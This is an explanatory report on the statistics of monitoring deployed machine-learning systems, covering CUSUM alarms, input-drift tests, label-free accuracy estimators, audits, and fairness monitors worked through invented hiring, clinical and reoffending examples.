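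The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page described in 1954, carries the evidence forward from case to case. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, set out a version for yes-or-no outcomes. The overseer first chooses the normal error rate, here 14.4%, and a rate that would be unacceptable, here 20%. The chart then works as follows:

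1. The sum starts at zero.
2. Each error adds ln(0.20 ÷ 0.144) = 0.33, because an error is 1.39 times as likely at the higher rate.
3. Each correct output subtracts 0.068, because ln(0.80 ÷ 0.856) = −0.068.
4. Whenever the sum would fall below zero, it returns to zero.
5. When the sum reaches 4, the alarm sounds.

An error, two correct outputs and another error would take the sum to 0.33, 0.26, 0.19 and 0.52 in turn. Without the floor at zero, a year of good performance would make the sum strongly negative, and a later deterioration would have to offset that before the alarm could sound.

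While the system performs normally, the sum tends to fall, by 0.0106 per case on average. At an error rate of 20% it tends to rise, by 0.0116 per case. A standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund turns these averages into waiting times. In its simplest form, with *h* for the limit:

average delay ≈ (*h* + e^(−*h*) − 1) ÷ 0.0116

average time to a false alarm ≈ (e^*h* − *h* − 1) ÷ 0.0106

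With a limit of 4, the alarm sounds about 260 cases after the error rate rises. If the rate never rises, a false alarm occurs about every 4,700 cases. At 50 applicants a week, the delay is about five weeks and false alarms are a little less than two years apart. Both times are actually somewhat longer, because the sum usually jumps past the limit instead of landing on it. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses the approximation with a correction for this overshoot.

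The four-weekly chart is slower but would give a false alarm only about once in 30 years. A CUSUM with equally rare false alarms would need a limit of about 6.75 and would detect the change after roughly 500 applicants, still a third fewer than 750.

### Where to set the limit

Moving the limit trades delay against false alarms. The figures below come from the same approximation, at 50 cases a week.

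| Limit | Average delay after a rise to 20% | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180 cases (3.5 weeks) | 1,500 cases (30 weeks) |
| 4 | 260 cases (5 weeks) | 4,700 cases (1.8 years) |
| 5 | 350 cases (7 weeks) | 13,400 cases (5 years) |

Raising the limit by one unit adds about 86 cases to the delay but roughly triples the time between false alarms. In general, the method's delay grows in proportion to the limit, *h*, while the average time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives a minimum of e^*h* for that time. Detection also takes longer when behaviour before and after the change is more alike, as *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) explains.

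Among all procedures with the same average time to a false alarm, none has a shorter worst-case delay in detecting a change than CUSUM. Moustakides proved this in 1986 for a problem posed by the statistician Gary Lorden, as *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) recounts. But the proof requires the overseer to know in advance the error rates before and after the change. In the example, the sum tends to rise only if the error rate exceeds about 17%. If the rate settled at 16%, the chart would take about 1,300 cases, or half a year, to raise an alarm. An employer that wants to detect a rise of that size has to design the chart for it and accept slower detection or more false alarms.

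When errors are rare, it is harder to detect a rise quickly without frequent false alarms. Sibanda and Sibanda applied CUSUM to births at Southmead Hospital in Bristol, where the adverse outcome was a low Apgar score (a rating of a newborn's condition) five minutes after birth. For women giving birth for the first time, the normal rate was 0.60%, and they wanted to detect a rise of about half. In their simulations, a limit of 1 gave an average delay of 710 births and a false alarm every 1,730 births, while a limit of 1.5 gave 1,300 and 4,420. They chose the lower limit because they considered a missed deterioration worse than an unnecessary investigation. On the 2005 records, the chart signalled at the 755th and 1,387th births in this group. The rate for the year was 0.81%.

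Even a justified alarm shows only that the rate has changed. Sibanda and Sibanda advise investigators to check the accuracy of the data before looking for any other cause.

### Late ground truth and stand-in outcomes

If the employer can judge recruits only after six months in the job, the same chart works but starts half a year late. The alarm would come about 31 weeks after performance began to fall. In that time the system would score about 1,560 more applicants and make about 87 more errors than at its normal rate.

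A surrogate outcome, which is known sooner than the true outcome and usually changes with it, can shorten the wait. In Feng and colleagues' example, an algorithm predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, and the hospital monitors how well it predicts five-day survival. They argue that a surrogate used this way need not meet the strict standards used in drug trials, because a false alarm about an algorithm does much less harm. That is reasonable for false alarms, but monitoring a poor surrogate can also miss a real fall in performance. The algorithm might still predict early deaths well while its predictions of later deaths get worse, so the hospital still has to check the 30-day outcomes when they arrive.

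### Tests for input drift

Inputs are available immediately, so many monitoring systems start with them. A drift test compares recent inputs with those from a reference period and calculates whether chance could plausibly explain the difference. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a dozen such tests and describes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as a general-purpose choice.

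For every possible value of an input, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of cases at or below that value in the two periods. The result is the largest difference between the shares. Suppose the hiring system has 1,000 reference recordings and 200 from the current month. The transcription tool gets at most 10% of words wrong in 60% of the reference recordings but only 48% of the current ones. If the gap is no wider at any other error rate, the result is 0.12. At the usual 5% significance level, the critical value is 1.36 × √(1/1,000 + 1/200) = 0.105. The result exceeds this value, so the test indicates drift.

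This test handles one input at a time. For images and other data with many dimensions, Dolin and colleagues suggest maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of cases within each period with the similarity of cases from different periods. This method needs a suitable measure of similarity. Any test may need large samples to detect a real change in such data.

Drift may do no harm if the changed input has little influence on the output, or if the mix of cases has become easier. If the share of non-native speakers among the applicants fell from 30% to 10%, a drift test could raise an alarm while the system's overall accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.2%. Large samples also make trivial differences statistically significant. With 10,000 recordings in each period, the critical value drops to 0.019, so a gap of two percentage points would count as drift. Running many tests adds false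 alarms. An employer that tested 40 unrelated inputs every month at the 5% level would get at least one false alarm in 87% of months.

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* that drift detection does not adequately measure how a shift affects performance. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose a separate test of whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed tolerance. This is what the overseer needs to know, but the test again requires the true outcomes.

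### Estimating accuracy without new ground truth

Several methods estimate performance directly from old cases with known outcomes and new cases whose outcomes are unknown. Machine-learning researchers call a known outcome a label.

**Importance weighting** recalculates past performance for the present mix of cases. Each old case gets a weight equal to its group's present share of cases divided by its original share. Suppose the share of non-native speakers rises from 30% to 60%. Each of the 300 non-native speakers in the original batch gets a weight of 60 ÷ 30 = 2, and each of the 700 native speakers gets a weight of 40 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.57. The system was right about 240 non-native and 616 native speakers, so the weighted total is 480 + 352 = 832 out of 1,000, an estimated accuracy of 83.2%.

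*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) states the usual assumption behind this calculation, that the inputs have changed but the relation between inputs and outcomes has not. In the example, the system must still be right for 88% of native speakers and 80% of the others. The old data must also contain enough cases of every kind that is now common. If a group grew from 1% to 30% of applicants, each of its ten members in the old batch would count 30 times, and one error among them would move the estimate by three percentage points.

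**Average thresholded confidence** estimates a system's accuracy on new cases from its confidence in each output. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use labelled cases to find the confidence level at which the share of outputs above it equals the share that are correct. If the system was right on 85.6% of the labelled cases, they choose the level that 85.6% of its outputs exceeded. They then apply that level to new cases. If 80% of the new outputs exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 80%. Some outputs above the level will be wrong and some below it right, but the estimate is accurate as long as these two groups are the same size.

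Performance estimates based on a model's confidence tend to be too high when inputs are far from the training data, because the model can be both wrong and confident, as Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) explain in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*. To correct for this, they measure how far each new case lies from its 25 nearest training cases in the model's internal representation. If this distance is greater than it is for 99% of validation cases, they count the case as an error, however confident the model is.

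**Confidence-based performance estimation**, or CBPE, requires calibrated scores. Humphrey, Kuberski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources*, give its formulas. With *s* for a score and *t* for the threshold at or above which the system gives a positive output:

true positives = sum of *s* over cases with *s* ≥ *t*

false positives = sum of (1 − *s*) over cases with *s* ≥ *t*

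true negatives = sum of (1 − *s*) over cases with *s* < *t*

false negatives = sum of *s* over cases with *s* < *t*

If five applicants have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, the system passes the first three. Among them, the expected counts are 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3 true positives and 0.7 false positives. Among the two it rejects, they are 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 true negatives and 0.4 false negatives. Performance can then be estimated without knowing which applicants were suitable. The estimated accuracy is (2.3 + 1.6) ÷ 5 = 0.78, and the estimated true positive rate is 2.3 ÷ (2.3 + 0.4), or about 85%.

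The estimate depends on how well the scores are calibrated. If the true chances for these five applicants were 0.7, 0.65, 0.55, 0.4 and 0.25, the expected accuracy would be 0.65, but CBPE would still give 0.78. Calibration can also fail because the mix of applicants changes. Suppose that among applicants with a score of 0.7, 67% of native speakers and 77% of the others are suitable. If 70% of the applicants with that score are native speakers, the overall share who are suitable is 70%, so the score is calibrated. If only 40% are native speakers, the share is 73% and the score is no longer calibrated, although nothing has changed within either group. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes a related problem in medical images, where one class is often much rarer than another, and adjusts the confidence separately for each class.

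Humphrey and colleagues used CBPE to estimate how well classifiers found quasars in different parts of the sky, and the estimates followed the true scores fairly closely. Staff of NannyML, a company whose open-source software includes CBPE, co-wrote that paper and several later ones on such estimators. In one of these, *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found that the best estimator depends heavily on the case.

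### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

All these estimators fail under concept drift that leaves the inputs looking the same. Applicants could cause such drift by using chatbots to write their answers. Suppose they start doing so and the hiring system again passes 376 of 1,000 applicants, but only 188 of those it passes are suitable, compared with 316 before. If the system is still right about 540 of the applicants it rejects, its accuracy has fallen from 85.6% to 72.8%.

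None of the methods could detect this change. A drift test would find no difference in the inputs. Every importance weight would equal 1, the same share of outputs would exceed the confidence level, and CBPE would add up the same scores as before, so all three estimates would stay at about 85.6%. A more sophisticated calculation could not help, because the change does not affect the unlabelled data.

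Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Perfect knowledge of the old data and of the distribution of the new inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new cases. That also requires assumptions strong enough to leave only one possible relation between inputs and outcomes. Anyone who knew that relation could also build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding that classifier.

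A visible change in the data can also have more than one explanation. Suppose the share of applicants whom the hiring system passes falls from 37.6% to 23.8%, and the overseer has no other information. The proportion of suitable applicants may have halved, as in the example of the careless advertising campaign, in which case only 66% of those who pass are suitable. Or more applicants may now resemble those whom the system used to reject, while an applicant of any given kind is as likely to be suitable as before. In that case 84% of those who pass are suitable. An employer who interviews everyone who passes would see about twice as many unsuitable applicants under the first explanation as under the second, but the 238 passes and 762 rejections fit both equally well.

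Statisticians call the halving of suitable applicants a label shift and the change in the mix of applicants a covariate shift. Garg and colleagues show, using continuous data, that a method that gives the right answer under one kind of shift gives a wrong answer under the other.

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) allows outcomes and a few inputs to change together, as long as the remaining inputs keep the same relation to the outcomes and to those few inputs. In its example, a company predicts which customers will leave. The rate of leaving rises in some American states and falls in others, but customers who leave in a given state otherwise look much as they did before. Assuming this is weaker and more realistic than assuming a pure label or covariate shift, but the company cannot confirm it without finding out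 whether some of its new customers left.

An estimate without new labels is therefore a forecast of the system's accuracy that assumes a stated relation still holds. It can be useful before the true outcomes arrive, particularly because a fall in the estimate is a reason to investigate. A steady estimate is much weaker evidence, because it would be just as steady after the kind of change that chatbot-written answers might cause.

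### Selective labels

Waiting does not help with selective labels, because the employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, and a deterioration may affect mostly them. Suppose that poorer transcripts cut the true positive rate for non-native speakers from 65% to 45%, with everything else unchanged. The system would reject 108 suitable applicants per batch instead of 84, but the share of recruits who turned out to be suitable would fall only from 84% to 83%, a change too small for any chart of recruits' performance to detect quickly.

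If every kind of case has some chance of being labelled, weighting can correct the imbalance. A labelled case that had a one-in-five chance of being labelled counts five times. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) uses this idea to evaluate audio classifiers when the labelled recordings are not typical of those the system receives. Weighting cannot help the employer, because a rejected applicant has no chance of a performance record.

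Medicine has a milder version of the problem, because patients whom doctors do not treat still have outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, consider algorithms that predict a patient's outcome under standard care alone. If doctors give extra treatment to high-risk patients, the remaining patients are mostly low-risk, so an overall error rate calculated from them is misleading. The researchers recommend comparing patients with the same risk score instead, and show that this is valid under either of two conditions.

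One condition is that, among patients with the same score and recorded characteristics, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have become ill without treatment. This fails if a doctor treats a patient because he looks grey and does not record that reason. The other condition allows such hidden reasons but requires their effect to stay constant over time. Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain score would have a complication under standard care, but only 22% of the untreated ones do, because doctors pick out the sickest for treatment. If the untreated rate later rises to 27% and doctors still choose the same way, the underlying rate must also have risen by five points, to 35%.

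The constancy condition can easily fail in practice. Doctors who come to trust an algorithm may treat more of the patients it flags, which changes the untreated group even if the illness and the algorithm stay the same. Feng and colleagues discuss an early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which clinicians' willingness to engage with alerts depended on their earlier experience of them.

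### Outcomes altered by the system's own use

A correct warning that prevents the event looks like an error. If an algorithm predicts dangerously low blood pressure, nurses give fluids, and the patient's blood pressure stays normal, the record contains a warning and no event, exactly as it would after a false alarm.

In an invented example, a system warns staff about 100 patients a month, 80 of whom would have an episode without treatment. Treatment prevents three-quarters of episodes. At first the staff act on half the warnings and prevent 30 episodes, so 50 of the 100 warnings appear correct. Once the staff trust the system and act on every warning, they prevent 60 episodes and only 20 warnings appear correct. A control chart would signal a fall in performance, although the system is as accurate as before and the staff are preventing twice as many episodes. As Feng and colleagues observe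 in their paper on quality improvement, a more effective algorithm will appear to deteriorate faster. Retraining on these records would make the algorithm worse, because it would learn that patients like those it had helped were in little danger.

The cleanest remedy is to withhold the prediction from clinicians for a random subset of patients and record those patients' outcomes. Feng and colleagues consider this the best approach statistically but say its ethics need examination. In the example, withholding one warning in ten would leave ten patients a month without a warning. If staff didn't notice the danger themselves, eight of these patients would have an episode, and treatment would have prevented six of those episodes. In return, the hospital would get an estimate of accuracy based on only ten patients a month.

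Statistical adjustment avoids the need to withhold warnings. Analysts estimate how likely each patient was to receive treatment and give more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. But they must know all the important reasons for treatment, even as practice changes. If doctors treat nearly every high-risk patient, the result also depends on the few they leave untreated, who may be unusual in other ways.

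### Random audits and their costs

The most reliable way to find out whether a system still works is to establish the true outcomes for a random sample of cases. Experts might re-read scans, re-examine benefit claims or interview applicants, ideally without seeing the system's output. Random selection makes the sample representative of all cases, so the resulting estimate of performance is valid even if the inputs or their relation to the outcomes have changed.

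The main drawback of auditing is the expert time it takes. Estimating an error rate of about 14% to within three percentage points takes roughly 530 cases, and to within five points about 190. Auditing fewer cases delays the alarm. If the employer audited one applicant in ten and plotted the results on the CUSUM chart with a limit of 4, the 260 cases needed to detect a rise to 20% would take a year to collect. Auditing every second applicant would cut this to ten weeks but require five times as many interviews each week.

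An employer can also audit rejected applicants. In the original batch the system rejected 624 people, 84 of whom were suitable. A random sample of 100 of the 624 would include about 13 suitable people, so the employer would estimate that between about 7% and 20% of those rejected were suitable, allowing for the margin of error. Given the 316 suitable applicants who passed, the true positive rate would then be between about 71% and 88%. This range is wide, but without an audit the employer would have no estimate. To observe job performance instead of relying on an interviewer's opinion, the employer would have to hire rejected applicants at random, and about 87 in 100 would be unsuitable.

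An organisation can get a more precise estimate from a small audit by combining it with an estimator. Suppose CBPE estimates accuracy at 85.6% for all 1,000 applicants. For a random 100 of them, it predicts 86 correct decisions, but auditors find only 76. The employer can lower the overall estimate by ten points, to 75.6%. This technique, called prediction-powered inference, does not assume that the estimator is right, because the audit is used to correct its bias. The margin of error is narrower than with the audit alone if the estimator predicts individual cases well.

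It helps if the organisation itself sets each case's chance of being audited, because it then knows these chances exactly, even if it deliberately audits more of the doubtful cases. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) also covers samples in which the chances of inclusion are unknown, for example because people in high-income areas can more easily attend medical appointments and so are more likely to have a diagnosis on record. Analysts must then estimate the chances, and a poor estimate can bias the result.

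Generated text is harder to audit because there is no single correct text to compare it with. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems that draft notes of medical consultations. One vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week, and clinicians cannot review text at that pace. Developers therefore use language models as judges of other models' notes. But across eight designs, these judges did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. A judge that misses omissions cannot refer them to a human, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of the notes that the judge passed.

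They also recommend hiding the judge's verdict from these reviewers, citing a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. They propose using a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge. Rising disagreement could mean that the judge, the note-writing system or the mix of patients has changed. The judge can re-score a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already assessed, which helps show whether the judge is the cause.

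Experts do not always agree on the truth either. When three urologists applied the same guidelines to 124 consultations, they reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Several clinicians may therefore have to read each note, which multiplies the work. Serious failures may also be rare. If 1% of the notes that a judge passes lack an important instruction, a random sample of 300 would contain three such notes on average, and about one sample in twenty would contain none.

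## Statistical theory: detecting unfairness in a stream of decisions

Fairness is harder to monitor than accuracy because it requires comparing groups, and the smaller group may supply only a few cases a week. With so few cases, chance can produce an apparent gap or hide a real one. Even with unlimited data, some fairness measures would conflict with one another, and many organisations would still lack records of which groups people belong to.

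### Small groups and wide margins

Suppose that 100 people a week apply through the invented hiring system, 70 of them native speakers, and that trained interviewers establish within days who is suitable. In an average week, 28 native speakers and 12 other applicants are suitable. The system's true positive rates are 85% and 65%, a gap of 20 points. The standard error of the gap measured in one week is:

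√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 28 + 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 12) = 0.153

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times this figure, or about 30 points. In a single week the overseer could easily measure a gap of 50 points, or one of 10 points in the opposite direction. After ten weeks the margin is about 10 points, and the gap is clearly distinguishable from chance. Overall accuracy has a margin of only 7 points after one week, because it is calculated from all 100 applicants.

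Doubling the number of native speakers would cut the one-week margin only from 30 points to 29, because the 12 suitable applicants in the smaller group account for four-fifths of the variance. Selection rates are calculated from all applicants, but here they differ by only 8 points, with a margin of 20 points after one week. That margin takes about six weeks to shrink to the size of the gap, compared with just over two weeks for the true positive rates. Gaube and colleagues suggest using days or weeks of data to monitor group fairness, but days would be too short in this example.

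Crossed groups, such as older women, make the shortage worse. They matter because a system can treat men and women alike, and young and old alike, and still disadvantage a crossed group. Suppose there are 100 suitable applicants in each of four groups, and the system passes 70 young men, 90 older men, 90 young women and 70 older women. The true positive rate is 80% for men, for women, for the young and for the old, but the rate for young men and older women is 20 points lower than for the other two crossed groups.

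If the employer divided both language groups by sex and three age bands, it would have 12 groups. With equal divisions, each of the six smaller groups would include two suitable applicants a week. Estimating a true positive rate of 65% to within 10 points takes about 87 suitable applicants, or 44 weeks. Testing 12 groups also produces more false alarms, just as testing many inputs for drift does. The usual correction divides the 5% significance level among the 12 tests, but then estimating the rate to within the same margin takes about twice as much data.

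### Tests that allow a look at any time

An overseer with a dashboard is unlikely to wait ten weeks before looking at it, and each look adds another chance of a false alarm. If the system is fair and the overseer tests all the data collected so far at the 5% level every week, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten weeks and 32% after fifty. If the overseer instead tests only that week's new data each time, the risk reaches 93% within a year.

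Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that remains valid however often someone looks. It follows the fortunes of an imaginary sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1. Each bet concerns a pair of suitable applicants, one from each group, and changes the wealth as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + *λ* × (*a* − *b*))

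Here *a* is 1 if the system passes the native speaker and 0 if not, *b* is the same for the other applicant, and *λ* is the stake, which the sceptic must choose before seeing the pair. With a stake of 0.5, the wealth grows by half if the system passes only the native speaker, halves if it passes only the other applicant, and stays the same if it treats both the same way. Starting from 1, a win followed by a tie and then a loss would take the wealth to 1.5, 1.5 and 0.75.

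If the system is fair, wins and losses are equally likely, and no way of choosing stakes can increase the sceptic's wealth on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. An overseer who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the system's whole life, even with daily checks. A CUSUM chart, by contrast, will eventually give a false alarm.

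In the example, the sceptic wins about 30% of the bets and loses about 10%. With a stake of 0.5, the sceptic's wealth reaches 20 after roughly 60 pairs on average, which takes five weeks at 12 pairs a week. A real test takes somewhat longer, because nobody knows the size or direction of the gap in advance. Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each pair using a standard learning rule.

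They also prove an upper bound on the expected number of pairs before the alarm. Apart from a constant factor, with Δ for the gap and *α* for the permitted risk of a false alarm, it is:

(1 ÷ Δ²) × ln(1 ÷ (Δ² × *α*))

Halving the gap from 20 points to 10 makes this bound about five times as large.

Given enough data, the test will detect any lasting gap, even one too small to matter, so Chugg and colleagues offer a version with a tolerance. The sceptic splits the starting money between two bets, one for each direction of the gap. Each bet gains only if the gap exceeds the tolerance, and the alarm sounds when either half has grown 40-fold. With a tolerance of 10 points, a gap of 20 points takes about as long to detect as a gap of 10 points does without one.

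The same method works if the system starts out fair and a gap opens later. The bound then increases by the time before the gap opened. A gap that opens and closes again may escape detection. To compare true positive rates, the employer must still know who was suitable, which selective labels often prevent. Comparing selection rates avoids that problem.

### Runtime monitors and their assumptions

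Runtime verification is a branch of computer science that checks programs while they run. Its fairness monitors give a range for the size of a gap, whereas a test gives only a verdict. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that update this range after every decision and need no access to the model. A pointwise guarantee of 95% means that at any one chosen time, the range has a 95% chance of containing the true value. A uniform guarantee of 95% means a 95% chance that the range contains the true value at every time, including all future times. Statisticians call a series of ranges with a uniform guarantee a confidence sequence.

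Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give formulas for the simplest case, in which the true rate never changes and the decisions are independent. With *t* for the number of cases and *δ* for the permitted chance of error:

pointwise margin = √(ln(2 ÷ *δ*) ÷ (2*t*))

uniform margin = √(1.1 × (2 × ln(π × ln *t* ÷ √6) + ln(2 ÷ *δ*)) ÷ *t*)

The table applies them to the smaller group's true positive rate, with 12 suitable applicants a week and *δ* at 5%.

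| Guarantee | Margin after ten weeks | Time until the margin is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approximation, for one planned look | 9 points | 7 weeks |
| Pointwise | 12 points | 15 weeks |
| Uniform | 26 points | 73 weeks |

A range guaranteed to hold at every look is wide for a small group, partly because these formulas have to hold whatever the true rate is. A pointwise range is enough for a report on a fixed date, but it is risky for a continuous alarm because, over an endless run, it will almost certainly be wrong at some time.

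Successive decisions may also depend on one another. Henzinger and colleagues model such decisions as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next event depend only on the current state. In their lending example, each applicant belongs to a group and has a credit score, and the bank grants or refuses the loan. If the monitor records all of this, the method mainly requires that every state keeps recurring. If the monitor records the group but not the credit score, the process must also have run long enough to settle into a stable pattern. Someone must then supply an upper limit on the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps the process takes to become independent of its starting point.

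Cano and colleagues show why the mixing time matters with a coin example, which corresponds to a system that passes 90% of applicants in one phase and 10% in the other, and rarely switches between them. The system's long-run rate is 50%, but a monitor designed for independent decisions could observe a single phase and report with high confidence a rate near 90% or 10%. Allowing for the mixing time prevents this mistake but requires many more cases. By their formula for the pointwise margin, a mixing time of ten steps requires 90 times as many cases as independent decisions do.

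Some systems change the people they judge. If a bank lends to people who are likely to default, defaults lower their credit scores, and the gap between groups may widen even though the bank applied the same standard to everyone. A voice assistant that understands non-native speakers poorly may drive them away, leaving fewer of their recordings for training the next version. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues built monitors for such cases in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023). They assume a known change function, which gives the effect of each event on a group's average. For example, if a default lowers a borrower's score by one point, it lowers the average of a group of 100 people by 0.01.

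The monitor subtracts the accumulated changes from the scores it records, estimates the group's starting average, and adds the changes back. This does not require information about the bank's lending policy, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the change function. If a recession lowered everyone's score and the function did not include this effect, the estimate would be wrong. The guarantee is also only pointwise.

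Estimating the long-run share of applicants a system passes requires some assumption about how the system behaves. The share passed so far is known exactly, but a system might reject everyone until a certain date and pass everyone afterwards. Until that date, its record would be identical to that of a system that always rejects. Cano and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that no monitor can estimate the long-run rate for every possible system.

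### Writing a fairness rule for a data stream

A monitor needs an exact definition of the events it counts. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) defines these events in RTLola, a language for specifying calculations on data streams. An RTLola specification has input streams, output streams calculated from them, and triggers that issue a warning when a condition is true.

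The main example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In a simplified stream, the tool rates person 0 from group A as high-risk and person 1 from group B as low-risk on 2 January 2013. The next day, the stream records that person 1 has reoffended. The specification links events that share an identity number and treats each person as a separate trial, so a single run of the system provides many cases for estimating a rate. It can also set time limits, such as counting only offences within two years of the assessment. Without a time limit, someone assessed yesterday could already count as not having reoffended.

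*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) adds operators for probabilities and a graphical display. A rule that issues a warning when two groups' true positive rates differ by more than a set limit now takes one line, where the earlier method needed at least five output streams. The complete true-positive specification for COMPAS shrank from 30 lines to 13. Shorter rules should make it easier for a compliance officer to check what the monitor counts. The display plots the rates as they change, with a dashed line for the limit and red bars for violations. FairMon can read ordinary data files or the EU's public database of content-moderation decisions.

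In the rules that Baumeister and colleagues show, the trigger compares the estimated gap with the limit and ignores the margin of error. If the hiring system were fair, with a true positive rate of 79% in both groups, a 10-point limit applied to each week's figures would still set off the trigger in nearly half of all weeks. FairMon users can reduce this problem by calculating rates over a longer period or by pulling estimates based on few cases towards a value chosen in advance. In the usual form of this adjustment, with a chosen value of 80% and a weight of ten cases, one pass among two suitable applicants would count as 75% instead of 50%. This makes false alarms rarer but delays genuine ones, and it lacks a betting test's known limit on false alarms.

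### Comparing similar individuals

Monitors of individual fairness check whether the system treated similar people alike. Unlike group measures, they can identify which output an overseer should question, so they are useful for real-time oversight as well as for finding patterns.

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that compares each new case with every earlier one. It raises an alarm when two inputs are closer than a set distance but their outputs are further apart than another set distance. For example, an employer might set the alarm for when two applicants' answers differ by at most 5 points on a similarity scale but their fit scores differ by more than 15. The monitor lists all the earlier cases that conflict with the new one so an expert can examine them. It has to store every past decision, while a group fairness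 monitor needs only a few running totals. Searching this growing record takes time, and much of the paper is about faster ways to do this.

One conflicting pair is enough to raise an alarm, so a group's small size is no obstacle. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of fairness, because people similar enough to reveal a problem may not have applied yet. It makes more sense to compare scores than decisions, because any system with a cut-off will give opposite decisions to some nearly identical applicants. If the cut-off is 60, for example, applicants with scores of 59 and 61 receive opposite decisions.

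Another method searches for hypothetical cases to compare with real ones, so it does not need to wait for a similar applicant. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) first developed it to expose diesel cars whose software cleaned the exhaust properly only under the conditions of the official test. The method searches for driving patterns that resemble the test but produce very different emissions. *Taming the AI Monster* (Baum, Biewer and colleagues) applies the same idea to an imaginary university that scores applicants for a doctoral programme. The score depends on the rank of an applicant's previous institution, their grades and a test result. An employee has to reject applicants with low scores unless she finds a problem with the scoring. For each real applicant, the monitor searches for a hypothetical one with a similar record and a suspiciously different score.

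What counts as suspicious depends on a "fairness contract" with three parts: a measure of distance between applicants, a measure of distance between scores, and a function *f* that relates the two. The system is fair to an applicant if, for every possible comparison:

distance between scores ≤ *f*(distance between applicants)

An older definition, Lipschitz fairness, allows the score to differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between applicants. This is too rigid for many tasks. If the university accepts a difference of 5 points between applicants who are 1 unit apart, the fixed multiple is 5, so the university must also accept a difference of 50 points at 10 units. With a more flexible *f*, it could allow 5 points at 1 unit and only 12 at 10 units. The older definition also compares all conceivable applicants, including implausible ones. The monitor checks only the people who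 applied, and guides its search towards comparisons likely to breach the contract.

A person still has to judge each alarm, because the difference may be justified. Someone also has to decide what makes two applicants similar, and that decision can itself be unfair. Baum and colleagues add that the method covers only unfairness that the system introduces, so it can miss unfairness in the data or in the final human decision. In the hiring example, the evaluation module might give identical transcripts identical scores, while the transcription module garbles the answers of non-native speakers. To detect this bias, a monitor would have to compare what the applicants actually said rather than their transcripts.

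### Fairness measures that conflict

More data cannot resolve the conflict between fairness measures that arises when the true outcome is more common in one group than in another. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Alexandra Chouldechova proved that equal calibration and equal error rates are then generally incompatible. Kleinberg and colleagues proved this for risk scores, with perfect prediction as the exception. Chouldechova's version concerns yes-or-no predictions and follows from a short formula. With *b* for the share of a group that has the outcome, *TPR* for the true positive rate, *FPR* for the false positive rate and *PPV* for the share of positive predictions that are correct:

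*FPR* = (*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)) × ((1 − *PPV*) ÷ *PPV*) × *TPR*

If *PPV* and *TPR* are the same in two groups but *b* differs, the false positive rates must differ too. The following example of an invented tool that predicts reoffending shows by how much.

| Invented example | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high-risk | 400 | 240 |
| Labelled high-risk and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
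| Correct share of high-risk labels | 75% | 75% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| Labelled high-risk but do not reoffend | 100 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 9% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool identifies the same share of people who reoffend in each. But among people who do not reoffend, those in group 1 are more than twice as likely to receive the label. If the developer equalised the false positive rates, at least one of the other two measures would become unequal.

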